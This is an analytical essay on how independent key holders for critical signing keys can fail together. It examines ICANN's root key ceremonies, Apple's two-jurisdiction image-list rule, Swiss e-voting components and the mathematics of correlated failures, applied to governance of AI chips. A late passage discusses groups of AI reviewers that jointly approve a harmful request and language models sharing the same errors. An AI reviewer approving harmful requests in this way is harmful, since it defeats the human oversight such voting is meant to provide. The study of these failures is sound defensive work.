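Since 2010, volunteers from many countries have helped guard the signing key at the top of the internet's naming system. The key's operator publishes who the volunteers are, what each holds and which staff roles work alongside them, so outsiders can tell how much control the volunteers really have.

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Its original design had no strong protection against forged answers, so engineers added a system of signatures called DNSSEC. Each level signs a record identifying the keys of the level below, so the root confirms the keys for .org, and .org confirms those for example.org. The top key is called the root key signing key, and software that checks DNS answers trusts it directly. Anyone able to sign with it could make false addresses pass the check,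 although they would still have to get the forged answers to their victims. If nobody could sign with it, the existing signatures would eventually expire and the software would reject genuine answers.

### What the representatives hold

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation based in California, runs the key through an affiliate. It has two secure facilities, one near each coast of the United States. About four times a year it holds a ceremony at which the root key signs the keys that Verisign, an American company, will use for the next three months. Verisign's keys then sign the list of top-level domains.

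ICANN calls the volunteers trusted community representatives, and they have two jobs. Fourteen are crypto officers, seven for each facility. ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) explains that each officer holds a physical key to a safe deposit box inside the facility. The box contains a smart card, and any three of the seven cards activate the hardware security module (HSM) that stores the root key. The cards stay in ICANN's building between ceremonies. Opening a box also takes a second key, which a staff member holds, according to the *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) from IANA, the ICANN function that manages the root.

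The other seven are recovery key share holders. Each keeps their own smart card in a tamper-evident bag, and any five of the seven cards can rebuild the key that decrypts the backups of the root key. ICANN keeps the encrypted backups.

The HSM contains the whole root key and signs by itself once three cards have activated it. None of the 21 holds a share used to make signatures, so an attacker who extracted the key from the HSM could sign without any officers. In true threshold signing, no single device contains the whole key.

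Three corrupt officers at one facility are enough to activate an HSM. To block signing there, five officers must refuse, and to block it at both facilities, ten must. The second facility makes signing harder to block, but it also gives an attacker another group of officers to corrupt. Recovery takes five holders to capture and three to block. This division is reasonable because ICANN needs the officers every few months and the recovery holders only after a disaster.

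### The one-in-a-million estimate

Using an HSM takes at least seven people: three officers, a ceremony administrator, an internal witness and two safe controllers. ICANN says it designed these combinations so that, if 5% of trusted people are dishonest, the chance of finding a group willing to collude is less than one in a million.

The arithmetic can be reconstructed. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is 3,760 in a million. Each safe controller comes from a separate pair, and the chance that a pair includes someone dishonest is 9.75%. The chance that at least three officers and someone in each pair are dishonest is therefore 36 in a million. If one particular administrator and one particular witness must also be dishonest, the chance falls to 0.09 in a million. If any of four people could fill each of those two roles, it would be about 1.2 in a million, slightly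 over the target.

All these figures assume that people are dishonest independently of one another. But the administrator, the witness and the safe controllers all work for the operator. If there were a 5% chance that one manager or court order could direct all four, the total would be 188 in a million, about 2,100 times the lowest figure. The officers would then provide nearly all the protection, so it matters whether anyone can bypass them.

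### Seventeen countries and one building at a time

The 21 active representatives live in 17 countries, including Chile, China, Sri Lanka, Tanzania and Zimbabwe, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. People affiliated with ICANN or Verisign cannot serve. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* asks for the broadest cultural and geographic diversity consistent with its other requirements. IANA lists the representatives' countries of residence, which don't reveal every citizenship or loyalty. The representatives also come from one technical community, and many probably know one another.

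Two of the seven eastern officers live in Five Eyes countries, one short of the three needed to activate an HSM. None of the western officers live in those countries. Three of the seven recovery holders live in the United States or New Zealand, enough to block a recovery. The officers and recovery holders are private individuals whose governments have no formal say in what they do, so these counts are only a rough check.

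The representatives have much more in common in what they depend on:

| Shared element | Could it bypass the representatives? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| ICANN as operator | Yes, if staff opened the officers' boxes | Cameras, logs, sealed bags and other staff |
| US jurisdiction | Yes, through an order to ICANN or a seizure | Courts and publicity |
| HSM model | Yes, if a flaw exposed the key | Certification and secrecy about the flaw |
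| Signing software | Possibly, by signing something other than what it displays | Code review and checks by Verisign |
| Ceremony script | Only if the witnesses missed a harmful step | Public scrutiny |
| The two buildings | No, but losing both would stop signing | Distance and backups |

ICANN is in the strongest position because it already has the HSMs, the cards and the second key to every box, and lacks only the officers' own keys. A locksmith could presumably open the boxes without them, and the 2024 procedure includes steps for when an officer's key is unavailable. Activation also requires a PIN, but ICANN's practice statement refers to the officers' "common PIN", so the PIN would do little to stop someone else from using an officer's card. Opening three boxes improperly would take several staff members and leave evidence. The recovery holders are harder to bypass because their cards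 are outside the building, but anyone who can activate a working HSM doesn't need a backup.

An American court or agency could pressure ICANN directly. ICANN lists private keys among its confidential information and reserves the right to disclose such information if it believes in good faith that legal process requires it. Read literally, this covers the root key, though the wording may be standard, and the HSM releases the key only in encrypted form. But a government could also order ICANN to sign something, which wouldn't require disclosing the key. A second facility doesn't protect against such an order, because the same operator runs it under the same national law. Rules for some other sensitive systems require separate operators or jurisdictions.

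A flaw in the HSM could expose the key without anyone entering the building. The root key is a 2,048-bit RSA key, and the ROCA flaw let attackers recover some RSA keys of that size from their public halves. ICANN requires checks that the key's two secret numbers are prime and a check of its public exponent, but a key with a flaw like ROCA could pass them all. There is no evidence that the root key has such a flaw.

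Software is a smaller danger because other people check its output. The signing computer has no network connection, and ICANN confirms the fingerprint of Verisign's request through a separate channel, such as a telephone call. Verisign later checks the resulting signatures against the published root key. Both checks are required and involve another company, unlike the check that Bybit's signers left incomplete.

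Verisign can also bypass the representatives without using the root key. Once the ceremony has approved its keys, Verisign can sign changes to the root zone for the next three months without any officer present. Anyone who stole one of those keys could sign false entries during that time.

### When nobody could travel

According to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, ICANN calls more than three officers to each ceremony in case of travel problems. This works well when the problems are unrelated. If each officer had a 10% chance of missing the ceremony, inviting three would leave a 27% chance of having too few, while inviting five would reduce it to under 1%. Those figures don't apply when a pandemic closes borders, because the same event can keep several officers away.

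IANA's records for 2020 list two US residents among the eastern officers and none among the western ones, so neither facility could gather three officers without international travel. Spreading the officers across countries protected the key against capture but made its use easier to block. This weakness remains, since only one of the fourteen officers now lives in the United States. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* tells representatives to keep a US entry visa if they need one, so American border officials could also stop ceremonies without any officer's help.

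ICANN adapted by signing further ahead. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, the ceremony in April 2020 covered three quarters instead of one, and another in February 2021 covered three more. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) describes remote attendance during the pandemic. Duane Wessels works for Verisign and Roy Arends for ICANN, so this is the operators' own account. An officer who attends by video can watch but can't unlock a box, so somebody else presumably had to open at least one.

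These adjustments kept the internet's names working, but they weakened the representatives' control. After the April ceremony, ICANN had signatures that would last until the end of March 2021. Even if all fourteen officers had refused any further involvement, they could not have stopped those signatures from taking effect.

ICANN's current rules allow the same approach in a future disaster. Both operators must consent and their executives must approve, but the rules don't require the representatives' agreement. A group of chip key holders could also sign updates in advance to survive an interruption. It would need to decide beforehand who could release them, because a stored signature remains usable after its signer changes their mind.

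### Replacing the HSM and the key

Another problem affected both facilities when support for ICANN's HSM model ended. In April 2023 ICANN had generated a new root key, KSK-2023, to replace the one in use. Wessels and Arends explain that ICANN retired KSK-2023 because of the HSMs and moved to a different vendor. It generated KSK-2024 on the new modules in April 2024 and copied it to the second facility that July.

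Relying on one product set ICANN back a year, even without a break-in. While ICANN was replacing the old modules, the new ones already held all of KSK-2024, so a flaw in the new model could have exposed it however secure the old model was. Changing vendors therefore didn't give the key the protection of two independent kinds of HSM.

KSK-2024 appeared in the root zone in January 2025, long before it signed anything, to give software time to register it as a trusted key. About 90% of the resolvers (the computers that look up names for users) in a Verisign study had accepted it after a one-month wait, according to a crypto officer's account published by LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean.

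The new key took over on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned but that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and delete it that April. The process will have taken three years, from generating the new key to deleting the old one.

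Much of that time went on reaching resolvers that ICANN doesn't control. Many of them update automatically, trusting a new key after seeing it for a set period in a root zone signed with the current key. Someone who captured the current key might therefore be able to introduce a successor of their own. Replacing a captured key safely may require each resolver's operator to install the new one without relying on the captured key.

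### Witnesses instead of separate machines

ICANN's designers could reply that this focus on shared equipment overlooks why the representatives are there, which is to help make misuse difficult to hide, even for someone who can get past the locks. *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) describes a "highly transparent process" with public signing ceremonies and an open design. IANA asks the officers to observe each ceremony and attest that it was conducted properly. Cameras also record access to the facilities, and an outside accounting firm audits the operation every year.

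Activating the HSM takes three officers, but a single honest one can raise the alarm. Suppose that four officers attend a ceremony, that all of them would recognise a forged request, and that each has an independent 5% chance of agreeing to keep quiet. The chance that all four stay silent is about 6 in a million. This protection depends on the officers not sharing an employer or government and on their understanding what they see, but it doesn't require them to watch different HSMs.

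Recognising misuse may be harder than this assumes. The officer writing for LACNIC said that the April 2025 ceremony was the first in their two years in the role to have no exceptions to the script. Most exceptions are presumably trivial, but a witness who sees them regularly has to judge which ones matter. Witnesses who all learned the procedure from ICANN might misjudge the same exception.

Misuse between ceremonies would be even harder to catch. The two facilities normally take turns, so an officer might not see their box for six months. ICANN's own staff review its logs after each ceremony and investigate alerts in between. The auditors are independent of ICANN and Verisign, although ICANN pays them. Auditors and honest witnesses would probably not notice an attacker who had worked out the private key from a flaw in the HSM and was using it elsewhere.

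ICANN aims to be able to publish a temporary replacement within 48 hours if it discovers that someone has captured the root key. Resolvers would remain exposed until they stopped trusting the old key, after which the false addresses would stop working. Much of the damage would be reversible, though not the theft of any private messages in the meantime.

Equally fast detection could help much less with an AI chip key. Suppose a captor issues week-long licences for a forbidden training run that takes 90 days, and the other holders notice on day 10. If they can make the chips reject the captured key that day, the run stops by day 17. If the key is fixed in the circuits, the captor can keep signing licences and finish the run, unless somebody cuts off the electricity or seizes the chips. A forged update that permanently disabled chips could do all its damage within hours.

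The risk of detection might still deter the captor. ICANN has a strong reason not to misuse the root key, because it would risk losing its role if its staff were caught. But a government that believed it was about to lose a war, or a decisive lead in AI, might accept being caught.

A waiting period could turn some of this detection into prevention. ICANN publishes a new root key in the root zone before it revokes the old one, and it can postpone or reverse the change at any stage until then. Holders of chip keys could likewise publish a signed update 30 days before any chip would accept it, and let a smaller group cancel it during that time. The smaller group would then have a veto, which it could use to block legitimate updates. The waiting period would also make the process useless for an emergency order to stop a training run under way, so the holders would need a faster procedure for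 emergencies, which a captor would try to use.

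## Rules that require independence: Apple's two-jurisdiction test and Swiss electronic voting

ICANN aims for the broadest practical diversity among its representatives but sets no test for it. Apple and the Swiss government each wrote a rule that a group of holders could fail. Apple's rule concerned which governments the holders answered to, and the Swiss rule concerns their machines and staff.

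### Counting each government once

In August 2021 Apple announced that its devices would check photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, against known images of child sexual abuse. The device would reduce each photo to a short fingerprint, designed to stay the same after resizing or cropping, and compare it with a list inside the operating system. Once an account had about 30 matches, Apple's servers could decrypt low-resolution copies of the matching photos. Apple's staff would review them and report genuine cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit.

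Anyone able to add fingerprints to the list could use it to search for other pictures, such as photos of a protest, on potentially more than a billion devices. Apple couldn't check the entries itself, because NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally possess the original images. In its threat model, Apple (2021) therefore assumed that an organisation might submit the wrong images by mistake or under coercion.

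Apple's main protection was to add a fingerprint to the list only if at least two child-safety organisations in "separate sovereign jurisdictions" had supplied it independently. This meant that no single government controlled both organisations.

Apple's test is a 2-of-n rule in which each submission acts as a signature and each government counts only once. If NCMEC and a second American body both supplied a picture, the picture would still have only one of the two signatures it needed. The flexHEG update program, by contrast, would count two signers from the same government separately.

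The rule was meant to stop a government from secretly ordering its own child-safety organisation to add political material. It would also have filtered out one organisation's mistake, unless another had copied it. Apple's stated aim was that users should not have to trust Apple, or even colluding bodies in one country.

Adding countries would have weakened this protection. With two countries, only one pair could collude, and either country could keep an image off the list by not supplying it. With ten, nine would have to withhold an image to keep it off, but any of 45 pairs could put one on. If each pair had an independent 5% chance of colluding, the chance of at least one pair colluding would rise from 5% to 90%. Apple could have avoided this by requiring more submissions as more countries joined, but its threat model specifies only "two or more".

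### Which two governments?

Eric Rescorla, then at the browser maker Mozilla, quickly raised the main objection in *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, a post on his blog Educated Guesswork. He pointed out that two governments could agree to put each other's unrelated images into their databases, perhaps through a formal arrangement such as Five Eyes. He also asked which organisation outside the United States would be the second source.

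*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a critique by 14 computer security researchers, gives the UK's Internet Watch Foundation as an example. The UK and the United States are separate sovereign states, so the pair would have passed Apple's test. They are also among the world's closest intelligence partners, although the dispute over the UK's secret order to Apple shows that they don't always want the same thing from the company.

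Abelson and colleagues also ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted the same list. Accepting it would let two close allies choose what to search for, but rejecting it would mean that legal separateness wasn't enough and that Apple had to decide which alliances were too close. Apple's threat model has no criteria for that decision, and any consistent standard would have had to consider the American and British pair too.

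Two organisations could also approve a bad entry without colluding. An attacker could alter a real abuse image so that its fingerprint matched that of a political photo, then wait for both organisations to add the image in good faith. The approvers would be honest but misinformed, as Bybit's signers were. NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation agreed in 2019 to exchange fingerprints, which makes the problem worse. If one organisation copies the other's list, an entry on both may have been checked by only one person.

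Apple planned to let outside auditors confirm, without needing to see the images, that every entry on the list came from both organisations. Users could check that their devices had the same list as everyone else's. This would have been an easy and fairly strong check that Apple was following its rule. But, as Rescorla noted in the same Educated Guesswork post, it would show only that organisations in two countries were willing to include an image, which might still have nothing to do with child abuse.

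Apple could also drop the rule, in one country or everywhere. Abelson and colleagues doubted that it could always resist pressure to do so. Apple had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

Human review would have been an obstacle to misuse, since Apple's reviewers would presumably have noticed that a protest photo wasn't child abuse. Every report would in effect have needed Apple's approval as well as submissions from two organisations. But a government that could force Apple to drop the two-country rule might also be able to tell the reviewers what to approve.

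### Thirty matches and a determined attacker

Apple's second safeguard, a threshold of 30 matches, also depended on independence, in this case between errors. In a test on 100 million ordinary photos, Apple found three false matches. It assumed a much worse rate, one in a million, and chose a threshold that would keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. If errors are independent, a threshold of 30 meets that target for libraries of up to about 5.8 million photos, far more than almost anyone has.

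This calculation is sensible for accidental matches, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who makes 30 innocent-looking pictures with fingerprints from the list and sends them to somebody. Abelson and colleagues report that within 48 hours of the fingerprinting code becoming public, anonymous programmers had made pairs of different pictures with the same fingerprint and released a tool for making more. Apple's answer was to check matches on its servers with a second, secret fingerprint before any person saw them.

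Apple postponed the launch in September 2021 and told *Wired* in December 2022 that it had abandoned the plan. In 2023 one of its executives argued, much as critics had, that scanning for one kind of content would open the door to bulk surveillance. The two-country rule was never used, so it is unknown whether governments would have tried to get round it.

### Four components, at least one of them honest

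Swiss cantons began trials of electronic voting in 2004 and paused them in 2019, when both available systems closed. The government then rewrote the rules. The current ordinance (Federal Chancellery, 2022) divides the most sensitive work among separate computers called control components.

The current system has four of these components online. While voting is open, they jointly produce codes that voters compare with a printed card to confirm that the system recorded their votes correctly. After voting closes, each component in turn shuffles the encrypted votes, so that nobody can connect a vote with a voter, and removes part of the encryption. A further component, which the canton keeps offline, completes the decryption.

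Article 8 of the ordinance requires voting secrecy and the proofs of a correct result to hold even if only one component in each group works correctly. For the four online components, this is meant to be a 4-of-4 rule.

Bryan Ford, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, examined the system for the government. In *Auditing the Swiss Post E-voting System*, Ford (2022) calculates that if each of the four components has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that all four are compromised is one in 100 million. But if a tenth of each component's risk came from something that compromised all four at once, that chance would be about 0.1%, or 100,000 times as high.

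Ford also notes that four essential servers are more likely to interrupt voting than one. If each has a 1% chance of an outage, the chance that at least one is unavailable is 3.9%. Swiss voters can vote by post instead, so an interruption matters less here than it would for chips that stop working when their licences expire.

### What the ordinance demands

The technical requirements, which Adamiste (2025), in *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system*, reproduces, are much more specific than Apple's test:

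- **Staff.** Nobody with physical or logical access to one control component may have access to another. Nobody may reach even one component without a second person knowing.
- **Equipment.** The hardware, operating systems and monitoring systems should be "as distinct as possible". Each component must be a physical machine, and the four should be on different local networks.
- **Detection.** Each component must recognise unauthorised access and alert the people responsible. They should also arrange external monitoring, such as cameras or tamper-resistant records of network traffic.
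- **Operators.** Article 8 calls for independent operation and supervision, but a canton may give the online components to a private company, and the requirements that Adamiste tested don't say that each component needs a different one.

The Federal Chancellery (2021) had used similar language in its draft, which defined control components as machines "operated by different persons". Four employees of one company would meet that requirement. The canton must keep at least one component that holds part of the decryption key, so the company can't decrypt the votes by itself. But no component outside the company helps produce the codes that voters check.

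### One organisation, four teams

Swiss Post, the state-owned postal company, runs all four online components. It also develops their software, having bought the rights to the source code from its former partner Scytl in 2020, according to Swiss Post's *FAQ Answers to frequently asked questions and definition of terms*. The machines are in a data centre belonging to PostFinance, Swiss Post's banking subsidiary.

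Stéphane Adamiste, of the security company Orange Cyberdefense, examined these arrangements for the Chancellery in September and October 2025. Each component had its own team, network and gateway for administrators. The four ran different operating systems: Red Hat, Debian, Ubuntu and Windows. However, three used the same model of server, and all four sent their logs to one central monitoring system. Swiss Post said that standard servers were more efficient and that four monitoring systems would be too complex. Adamiste accepted these reasons and judged the requirement met, so in practice the operator's convenience limited what "as distinct as possible" required.

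The identical servers are less worrying than they look. Red Hat, Debian and Ubuntu are all versions of Linux, so a flaw in Linux could open three components at once, but an attacker who needs all four would still have to break into the Windows machine. With a 4-of-4 rule, one component that is really different can protect the whole group. The dangerous links are the ones that reach every component, and Ford had found several of these in his earlier audit:

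| What the components shared in 2022 | How it could affect all four | Ford's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Control software | The same bug could exist in every component | Have separate teams write their own versions |
| Java code libraries | A flaw in one library could affect every operating system | Trace the shared libraries and use alternatives |
| Operator and data centre | One organisation's failure could spread | Pay other organisations to run some components |
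| Logging and control panel | An intruder could hide attacks from all four teams | Analyse and justify the shared service |
| Purchasing department | Somebody could tamper with every delivery | Let each team buy its own hardware |
| Keys to the equipment cages | One official's office held all of them | Fit two locks, with one key held by the component's team |

Ford expected that the more ambitious of these remedies might need a new generation of the system and another five to ten years of work. He found no critical vulnerability that clearly broke the system's own security goals, and saw no clear reason to stop a limited group of voters from using it cautiously. His criticism was that the system had four components but did not get the full benefit of having four.

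Unlike Crypto AG, which kept its designs secret, Swiss Post publishes the source code of the shared software and rewards people who find faults. This makes a deliberate backdoor harder to hide, but any bug that reviewers miss is still likely to be in all four components.

### Who had the keys

Adamiste's team visited one of the data centres on 17 September 2025. Each of the six members of the physical access team could reach all four components, so a single corrupt or careless employee could have undone much of the separation. The log of the latest physical work contained only one name, although the rules required two people.

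Swiss Post responded quickly, and from 7 October the employees who worked on the machines no longer knew the codes to the safes that held the keys. By December each component had its own rack with a different lock, and the keys were in separate safes. Adamiste closed both findings based on a written report.

More than three years earlier, Ford had warned about one office holding every key, and Adamiste's company had carried out further examinations in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Some of these covered only particular changes, so the examiners may have had no reason to look at the cages again. Still, a link between all four components had either remained or returned despite almost yearly examinations.

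Most of the 2025 examination consisted of interviews and documents, and Adamiste states that the team assumed Swiss Post's answers were honest. On paper, separate groups of people managed separate machines. The examiners found the two failures involving physical access when they went to the room and looked at who could open the racks.

### When four components protect like one

Separate staff and machines help only if the components check one another's work. In the version that Ford examined, each component produced a mathematical proof that it had shuffled the votes correctly, but only the auditors checked that proof, and the rules seemed to allow a single auditor. However different the four components were, an attacker could therefore have changed the result by corrupting only one of them and the auditor's computer.

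Ford recommended that each of the four components check all the earlier proofs before doing its own work, and that all four sign the final result. Swiss Post had already written the code for checking the proofs, so this would have cost much less than building four different versions of the software.

The developers found a similar weakness after three outside experts asked how the components checked that they had the right public key for an election. *Insufficient Signature Validation of the Election Public Key* reports that an attacker who controlled the voter's software, the voting server and one control component could attack the check that lets voters confirm their votes. The other three components could be honest and still fail to prevent the attack because they didn't properly verify a key that came from elsewhere, a flaw that an audit of locks and operating systems would not have found.

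### What each rule would have caught

Both rules can be tried on the earlier cases. For Ronin, a company takes the place of a government in Apple's test:

| Case | Count each government or company once | Separate staff and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG's customers | Missed, because they were separate governments | Caught, if they had compared suppliers |
| Ronin | Caught, because the attackers would have had two votes out of the five needed | Caught, because one company could sign for five validators |
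| Multichain | Missed, if the operators were legally separate | Caught, because one account reached every server |
| Two allied governments that agree to cooperate | Missed | Missed |

The Crypto AG row shows an advantage of looking at equipment. Iran and Iraq could see that they had the same supplier without discovering who owned it. Under the Swiss rule, that fact alone would have raised a concern, although the rule would have missed a second manufacturer that the CIA also secretly controlled.

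Counting each company once would have stopped the Ronin theft, but it would also have let any two operators block withdrawals. Ronin's nine validators would have had at most six votes between them, with five still required. Neither rule would have led anyone to examine the web page that deceived Bybit's signers, since neither covers where key holders get their information.

Swiss Post's four teams meet the Swiss requirements, but under Apple's test they would count as one, because they all work for the same company under the same government. Swiss Post checks its employees' criminal records and has them sign confidentiality agreements, which may keep out some untrustworthy people. Neither measure prevents a chief executive or a Swiss authority from giving all four teams the same instruction.

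Apple's test would have taken very little work to apply, because anyone can look up which country an organisation belongs to, and this rarely changes. The Swiss examination covered 124 criteria and took two months of interviews, document checks and a site visit, and one spare key could have made its conclusions out of date the next day. A state's alliances can also change, but Apple's test would not have detected this.

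The Swiss approach would be harder to use for AI chip keys because it depends on inspection. Swiss Post must admit the Chancellery's examiners to get approval to run elections, but China and the United States might each refuse to let the other's inspectors see how they store a key share. They might accept examiners from a third country, or agree to disclose only the make of their equipment and the names of their contractors. Disclosure alone would make it possible to enforce a limit on how many holders use the same vendor, but it would leave unverified who can open the cabinet where a share is stored.

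## Estimating the probability that holders fail together

A group of holders can pass Apple's or the Swiss ordinance's test for separateness and still have some chance of failing together. That chance determines whether the risk of capture for a 5-of-7 key is as low as the 6 in a million that full independence would give.

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s and 1980s. Some proposed making critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote on each answer. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the teams make different mistakes.

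### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each student so that the tests wouldn't remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of an older, heavily tested program.

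Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. Given those individual failure rates, if failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 127 cases, and three or more in less than one. In fact, two or more failed in 1,255 cases, about ten times the prediction, and three or more failed in 704, more than 1,000 times the prediction. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The underestimate for three or more failures is more worrying because capturing a key takes several holders.

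The two universities are about 3,000 miles apart, yet all the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. One task was to check whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others.

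Programs with the same mistake did not always fail on the same cases. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, but this made two or more of them fail on the same case only eight times. Conversely, Knight and Leveson later found that faults in unrelated parts of two programs could make both fail on the same input. An adversary looking for any weakness in each key holder could likewise make several fail together, one through a corrupt clerk and another through an old server.

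Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had used students, a small problem and no rigorous method. They argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In 1990 Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, at least where the critics had published failure rates. Knight and Leveson also found no sign that the critics' latest study had tested independence, and its specification had prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ.

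That is one side's account of a bitter argument. But NASA's follow-up, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs from four universities, also rejected independence, according to Knight and Leveson, and one of the critics took part in it. The objection about scale is fairer, because none of the 27 programs was much longer than 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the result might not extend to other problems.

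Separate versions still helped. When three of the programs voted, the average failure rate fell from about 700 per million to 40, though it would have fallen to about 1 if the programs had failed independently. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three did considerably worse than some single programs. A chip key has only one group of holders, so a good average over all the groups that designers might have chosen gives only limited assurance about that one.

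### Why people who never meet make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already offered the explanation that some inputs are hard for everyone. They write θ(x) for the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. Separately written programs, even by programmers who have never heard of one another, fail independently if and only if θ is the same for every input.

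For key holders, x can stand for an attack and θ for the chance that a holder falls to it. Suppose half of all attacks are crude and half are skilful, and each holder has a 1% chance of falling to a crude attack and a 9% chance of falling to a skilful one. The average is still 5%. The chance that two particular holders both fall is the average of 0.01² and 0.09², or 0.41%, compared with 0.25% if holders fell independently. The chance that at least five of seven fall is 53 in a million, nearly nine times the independent figure.

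Nothing passes between the holders in this example. For any given attack, they stand or fall independently. But if one of them falls, the attack was probably a skilful one, which is bad news about the rest. In general, for two holders,

P(both fall) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

and for a k-of-n group,

P(capture) = the average over all attacks of the sum, from j = k to n, of C(n, j) θʲ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʲ

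where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders out of n.

The same arithmetic applies to a single attacker of unknown capability. A designer who thinks the attacker is equally likely to have a 1% or a 9% chance of compromising each holder should also put the chance of capture at 53 in a million. From the designer's point of view, the failures of seven holders are therefore correlated even if they share no ally, supplier or adviser, because they all face the same attacker and its capability is unknown.

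Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how varying difficulty affects voting programs, using a pattern of difficulty they assumed rather than measured. A vote among five programs cut the failure rate about a hundredfold, but would have cut it more than 100,000-fold if the programs had failed independently. They found that extra versions can even do harm on inputs that defeat more than half of all programmers, because a larger vote is more likely to go wrong. The corresponding danger for a 5-of-7 key is an attack with more than about a 71% chance of succeeding against each holder. Adding holders and raising the threshold in proportion won't stop such an attack.

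Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that use different methods and so find different inputs hard. If one method has difficulty θ₁ and the other θ₂, then

P(both fail) = mean of θ₁ × mean of θ₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Two versions can then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

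This is the best mathematical argument for choosing holders from rival camps. Suppose that the attacker is equally likely to be the leader of either of two blocs, and that a holder has a 9% chance of giving in to its own bloc's leader and a 1% chance of giving in to the other. Each holder's average risk is again 5%:

| Seven holders, k = 5 | Capture, per million |
|---|---|
| All from one bloc | 53 |
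| Independent | 6 |
| Four from one bloc, three from the other | 1.7 |

The benefit depends on the blocs having opposite weaknesses and no important weakness in common. Iran and Iraq both bought their cipher machines from Crypto AG, so they shared a weakness even though they seemed to meet that condition during their war. Differences also help when the weaknesses are not fully opposite. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case even where the covariance is not negative.

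### Operating systems and AI models

In 2011 Miguel Garcia, Alysson Bessani and colleagues studied how often operating systems share flaws, comparing about 15 years of entries for 11 systems in the US government's vulnerability database. Several combinations had few recorded flaws in common, while closely related systems, such as successive versions of Windows, shared many. This supports mixing operating systems from different families. However, the database lists only published flaws, and a capable attacker may use one that nobody has reported.

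Language models have revived interest in N-version programming by making extra versions cheap to produce (The Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming*, 2026). But models can make the same mistakes as each other, just as programmers do. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same provider or design made more similar errors, and the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their providers and designs differed.

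*The Honest Quorum Problem*, a preprint by He and Yu (2026), examines groups of AI reviewers that follow every rule of a voting protocol and still approve a harmful request. This problem would matter if governments used AI systems to review chip updates before signing them. The paper proposes using test cases to estimate the largest number of honest reviewers likely to approve the same bad request, then setting the threshold higher than that number plus the number of malicious reviewers. With a 5-of-7 rule and one malicious reviewer, the group could tolerate at most three honest reviewers making the same mistake. If all seven governments rented the same model, all seven reviewers could easily approve the same bad request.

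He and Yu argue that a different model, prompt or provider counts as an improvement only if it measurably reduces the chance of such joint failures. That standard suits human holders too, although testing a foreign ministry on 10,000 cases would be much harder than testing an AI model on them.

### Three measures

Pairwise correlation, written ρ, has a simple interpretation when every holder has the same chance p of falling. Given that one holder has fallen, the chance that another has fallen too is

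p + ρ(1 − p)

With p = 5%, the chance that a second holder fails once the first has failed is 5% if the correlation ρ is 0, 14.5% if it is 0.1, and 100% if it is 1. An expert who doesn't know what ρ is might still be able to say how worried they would be about Australia's share after learning that somebody had stolen New Zealand's.

**The effective number of holders** converts ρ into a head count. When holders tend to fall together, the fraction of them that falls varies more from one occasion to the next. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of that fraction is p(1 − p)/n multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. A smaller group of independent holders would have the same variance if its size were

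n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For seven holders with ρ = 0.1, the effective number of holders is 7/1.6, or about 4.4. It stays below 1/ρ, here 10, however many holders join.

**The beta-factor model** comes from nuclear safety, where Karl Fleming proposed it in 1975 for backup equipment that might fail all at once. It assigns a fraction β of each component's risk to shared causes that hit every component, and treats the rest as independent. Ford's estimate for the Swiss voting system used the same idea with β = 0.1. For key holders,

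P(capture) = βp + (1 − βp) × P(at least k of n fall independently)

where each holder's independent chance is now q = (1 − β)p / (1 − βp), so that its total risk remains p.

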